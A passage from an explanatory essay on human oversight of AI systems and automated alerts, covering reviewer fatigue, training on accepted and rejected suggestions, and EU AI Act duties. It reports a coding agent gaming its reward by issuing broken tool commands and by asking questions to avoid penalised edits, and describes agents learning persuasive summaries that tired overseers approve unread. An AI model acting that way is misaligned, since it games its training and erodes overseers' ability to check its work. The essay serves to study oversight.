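| Inattentive person answers everything | 10,000 | 168 | 98 |
| Classifier alone, no appeal | 0 | 34 | 39 |
| Attentive person answers what the classifier blocks | 205 | 67 | 2 |
| Inattentive person answers what the classifier blocks | 205 | 173 | 0 |

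A person who reviews only the actions a classifier blocks can't catch anything the classifier missed. They can approve good actions that were wrongly blocked, but any bad action they approve gets through along with those the classifier missed. If they remain as inattentive as before, the classifier adds no protection. This arrangement works only if people pay more attention to each prompt when there are 205 than when there are 10,000, which is plausible but untested. Claude Code avoids much of the problem by usually returning a block to the agent, which looks for a safer route. It asks the user only if the agent needs permission or can't make progress.

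About 81% of the 205 blocked actions are bad, so a high share of correct rejections would be weak evidence of the reviewer's judgment, as with a hospital's poor alerts. The log would contain no human answer for the 34 bad actions that the classifier allowed, so somebody would have to sample the allowed actions to find them.

A higher share of bad proposals also changes how people judge. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets were rare. Reviewers who see mostly bad actions should catch more of them but also reject more good ones.

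In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found this pattern when radiologists read 758 breast X-rays, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when other radiologists had read the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. But they also recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% in ordinary screening. The likelihood ratio of a recall was 2.5, down from about 39 in ordinary screening.

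A laxer criterion can't be the whole explanation, because d′, which measures how well readers distinguish cancers from healthy cases, also fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. The study's radiologists were different people from those in ordinary screening and, unlike them, had no earlier images or patient history. When the study's radiologists later read the images with an AI system set for ordinary screening, they wrongly recalled only 14% of healthy women but caught 75% of the cancers.

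The cases that reach a person may also be harder. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, and the clinicians found the cases slightly more difficult. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people looked for animals in photographs that an AI had passed on to them. Their accuracy depended on whether they knew that the AI had deferred and what it had predicted.

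Fewer prompts also give people less practice at recognising bad commands, which could worsen the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Extra training cases could help, but they may also shift the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated screening task also helped people find more real ones, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

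Adding a few bad cases may barely change how much evidence reviewers need before they reject one. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra cancer cases into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing, but they missed more cancers than colleagues who read the cases in a laboratory session where cancer was common. A company could plant bad commands this sparsely to measure how often its developers catch them, but it would probably need to plant many more, and give feedback, to improve that rate.

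## How rejections are used in training, tuning and legal oversight

An organisation can act on people's answers without checking them against planted errors or an expert's verdict. AI companies train models on the answers, hospitals can use them to decide which alerts to switch off, and a regulator may read them as evidence that a person is in control.

### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

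The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these answers. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's outputs more likely when a high reward follows them. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

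0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly stopped showing ones they would have rejected.

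Accepting a code suggestion takes a keypress and rejecting it takes no action, so rejection is the default, as with medical alerts. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method. The software records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it can record one when the programmer is away and hasn't seen the suggestion.

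If programmers overlook a share h of the suggestions, a suggestion that they would accept with probability p after reading it is accepted with probability (1 − h) × p. The model then learns to show only suggestions for which p is above 0.25 ÷ (1 − h). If programmers overlook half of the suggestions, p must be above 50%, twice the 25% threshold the designers chose.

This may not matter much for Tab, because a suggestion that nobody has time to read is a distraction even if the code is right. The rejection is a reasonable label for whether the suggestion was worth showing at that moment. A company that used the same log to teach a model good programming would be treating rejection as a label for whether the code was correct, and it is a much worse label for that.

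Cursor also trains its agent, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An edit's survival is probably a better signal than a click, since a programmer may remove a bad edit later. But edits that nobody read also survive, at least until they cause problems.

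Human answers play a smaller role in how GitHub says it trains a similar suggestion feature for Copilot. A large language model grades the suggestions against written criteria, and reinforcement learning uses those grades. GitHub uses programmers' answers later, when it tests promising versions on a small share of users and compares how often they accept or hide suggestions. It tested nearly thirty versions over one summer before it found one good enough to release. Choosing a version this way still favours whatever people accept, but much more weakly than training on every answer would.

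### How habit mislabels training data

Suppose a company labels every accepted proposal "good" and every rejected one "bad", then trains a model on the labels. The table shows the mixture model applied to 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals labelled good | Good proposals labelled bad | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 40 | 490 | 5.3% |
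| Approves 80% unread | 168 | 98 | 2.7% |
| Dismisses 80% unread | 8 | 7,938 | 79% |

The developer who approves most commands unread produces fewer wrong labels than the attentive reviewer, because 98% of the commands are good. A company that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore prefer the inattentive one, who labels 84% of the bad commands as good.

Training that uses both approvals and rejections depends on the difference between the approval rates of good and bad proposals. The attentive reviewer approves 95% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, a difference of 75 percentage points. Habitual approval changes these rates to 99% and 84%, and habitual dismissal changes them to 19% and 4%, so the difference falls to 15 points in both cases. Both habits therefore weaken this training signal equally, although only habitual dismissal sharply reduces the likelihood ratio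 of a rejection.

The difference is still in the right direction, so a company can compensate by collecting more answers. To detect it with the same confidence, the company would need about 17 times as many answers if people approve by habit and 23 times as many if they dismiss by habit. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so random inattention may be only a minor problem at that scale. Inattention does more damage when it depends on how a proposal looks, because the model can then learn to produce proposals that people don't examine.

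### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on approvals could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently. If the company counts the approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output gives the next overseer less reason to think, so approvals become even less careful. This can happen without the company intending it, if it rewards approval when it wants correct work that somebody has checked.

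An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. An agent can describe a command plainly, including what it is unsure about, or write a short, confident summary. Developers examine half of the commands with plain descriptions and a tenth of those with confident summaries, and they approve the rest without examining them. When they examine a command, they are as accurate as the attentive reviewer. They therefore approve 60% of bad commands with plain descriptions and 92% of those with confident summaries. They approve 97.5% of good commands with plain descriptions. Replacing a bad command's plain description with a confident summary raises its chance of approval by 32 percentage points, while proposing a good command with a plain description instead would raise it by 37.5. If developers examined every command, the description would not affect approval.

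Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it, but they give evidence about its separate steps. They cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These findings make the loop plausible, but they don't show that approvals from tired people have changed any model.

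Cursor's experience is more direct evidence that an agent can learn to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this change through monitoring and corrected the reward. Both problems came from flaws in how Cursor calculated rewards and did not depend on user fatigue. The second problem also made Composer consult people more, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect training to make approval smoother.

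Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they need the work done, and that every trick the company discovers helps it repair the reward. They say that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably reply that a tired user's approval doesn't capture what the user wants. Cursor also expects better feedback as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. But in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who checked finished answers missed nearly half of the wrong ones.

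Companies can weaken the loop by relying less on users' approvals, as GitHub does with its automated grader. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also weakens human feedback as a way of correcting the model. They recommend auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on answers from the start of long sessions and another on answers to similar proposals from the end. Attentive reviewers could then check whether the second copy produced worse proposals or more persuasive descriptions.

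### Switching off alerts by override rate

A hospital that wants fewer alerts can rank them by override rate and switch off those overridden most often. This removes noise if doctors override the alerts because the advice is bad. Xie and colleagues list alerts that require no action among the digital burdens on nurses, so removing useless ones is worthwhile. But doctors may also override an alert because they have stopped reading it. The table uses the mixture model again to compare a rare alert that usually gives bad advice with a frequent one that usually gives good advice.

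| | Poor alert, rarely shown | Sound alert, often shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that give bad advice | 95% | 20% |
| Override rate if doctors read every alert | 76% | 20% |
| Override rate if they dismiss 80% of both unread | 95% | 84% |
| Override rate if they dismiss 80% of the poor alert and 95% of the sound alert unread | 95% | 96% |

If doctors dismiss both alerts unread equally often, the ranking is still correct, but a hospital that removed every alert with a dismissal rate above 80% would remove both. If doctors dismiss the sound alert unread more often because they see it more, the ranking reverses and the sound alert is removed first.

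Reviewing a small sample of overrides would usually prevent this mistake. At the rates Nanji and colleagues found among outpatients, reviewing 20 charts for each type of alert would be expected to yield about 18 appropriate overrides for allergy alerts and two for kidney alerts. That difference is large enough to tell the alerts apart, even if reviewers make some mistakes.

There is still a case for switching off an alert that is usually right but that almost nobody reads. In the last row of the table, doctors follow only 38 of the 800 good warnings in every thousand alerts, so the hospital would lose little protection and might free up attention for other alerts. However, the other 762 warnings concern real risks that the alert is not prompting doctors to act on. If the hospital removes the alert without replacing it, those risks remain but no longer appear in the log. Redesigning the alert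 or sending the warnings to a pharmacist could reduce the load while still trying to protect those patients.

If software hides a proposal, its developers can't learn whether a person would have accepted it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an older filter in GitHub Copilot that skipped any suggestion with a score below 15%. They think the score estimated the chance of acceptance. One of its eleven inputs was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so a programmer who rejected one suggestion while distracted could have made the filter more likely to hide the next. To find out whether the filter was too strict, the company would have had to show a few low-scoring suggestions at random.

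A similar temptation with AI agents is to stop asking users about commands they nearly always approve. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If these commands had formed one type, a company that stopped asking about every type approved more than 85% of the time would have stopped asking about them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's current text requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not specifically address habitual rejection, so a doctor who dismissed every recommendation without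 reading it would at least be using the power to override.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of wrong matches, together they catch 96%. If each catches only 16%, like the developer who approves most commands unread, together they catch 29%. The second reviewer adds even less if both tend to miss the same errors.

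The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Neither article limits the number of cases per reviewer or sets a minimum time per case. A regulator could still argue that a reviewer with far too many cases lacks the necessary support, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at the speed such a caseload requires.

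These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which could address workload in more detail.

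The article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the rule on awareness for placing the duty mainly on providers, not adequately addressing the effects of design and working conditions, and being difficult to enforce. Providers can warn reviewers about automation bias, but knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants widened their idea of "blue" despite a warning. That was a different bias, but it gives some reason to doubt that a warning in a manual will keep a busy reviewer attentive.

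### What a log of rejections can prove

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence that their oversight works and assume that this is enough. A log of rejections is better evidence because it shows that staff can refuse the system's recommendations in practice, although it doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones.

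A log can, however, prove that oversight is failing. If reviewers reject a share r of all recommendations and an independent audit finds that a share b are bad, then

catch rate ≤ r ÷ b

because the reviewers can't have rejected more bad recommendations than they rejected in total. If recruiters reject 3% of a system's recommendations and 10% are bad, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones, even if every rejection was correct. If only 1% are bad, the same log is consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 100%. An auditor then has to plant errors or check a sample of approvals to learn more.

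### Green's critique and the case for a human decision

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. This makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. Workload is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's remark that the people who oversee algorithms "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

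Green would rather make institutions responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review both. This reverses the burden of proof, because a policy that merely requires a human reviewer presumes that the reviewer will be effective. It would also favour testing reviewers at the workload they will have on the job, since a trial with rested staff and ten cases a day provides little evidence about oversight in an office that handles hundreds.

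The evidence on human overrides is mixed. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm, but the best tenth did better. Staff at the child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow recommendations based on wrong scores. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can't list all the ways an agent might fail before they release it, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. Even an inattentive reviewer who catches 16% of bad commands prevents some harm, provided the organisation doesn't drop other safeguards because of that reviewer.

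People affected by a decision may also want to explain circumstances that the system doesn't record, and to ask somebody to justify the result. This is a reason to keep a human decision-maker whether or not people catch more errors than machines. The reviewer needs enough time to listen and the authority to change the outcome, so someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day can't fill this role either. Green's proposal is compatible with keeping a human reviewer for this purpose, since an agency could show that it has given the reviewer that time and authority.

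### Who takes the blame

A clerk who must process 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the clerk can check only 80. Even with the attentive reviewer's skill, the clerk would catch at most 27% of the bad recommendations, unless they could tell in advance which ones to check. When a bad one causes harm, the log shows that the clerk approved it, although whoever set the quota made it impossible to check two-thirds of the cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called an operator who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

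The AI Act gives the clerk some protection in principle, because the duties in Article 26 fall on the employer. An employer that provides neither the time nor the training for a proper check would struggle to claim that it gave the necessary support. But Article 14 places other duties on the AI system's provider, so after an accident the employer and the provider could blame each other, and both could blame the clerk.

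*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) identifies who can act on each risk in its framework, which suggests a useful way to assign responsibility. One risk is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". The clerk can't fix that, but the organisation can run fewer agents, hire more reviewers or stop certain actions automatically.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and keeping oversight separate from roles that benefit from approval. The second recommendation is hard to apply to a developer working alone with a coding agent, who both reviews its commands and wants the task finished. In a larger organisation, investigators also need logs that record each reviewer's caseload and the information on their screen, as well as their answers. These records give investigators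 a much better chance of telling a careless approval from one that the reviewer could not realistically have checked.
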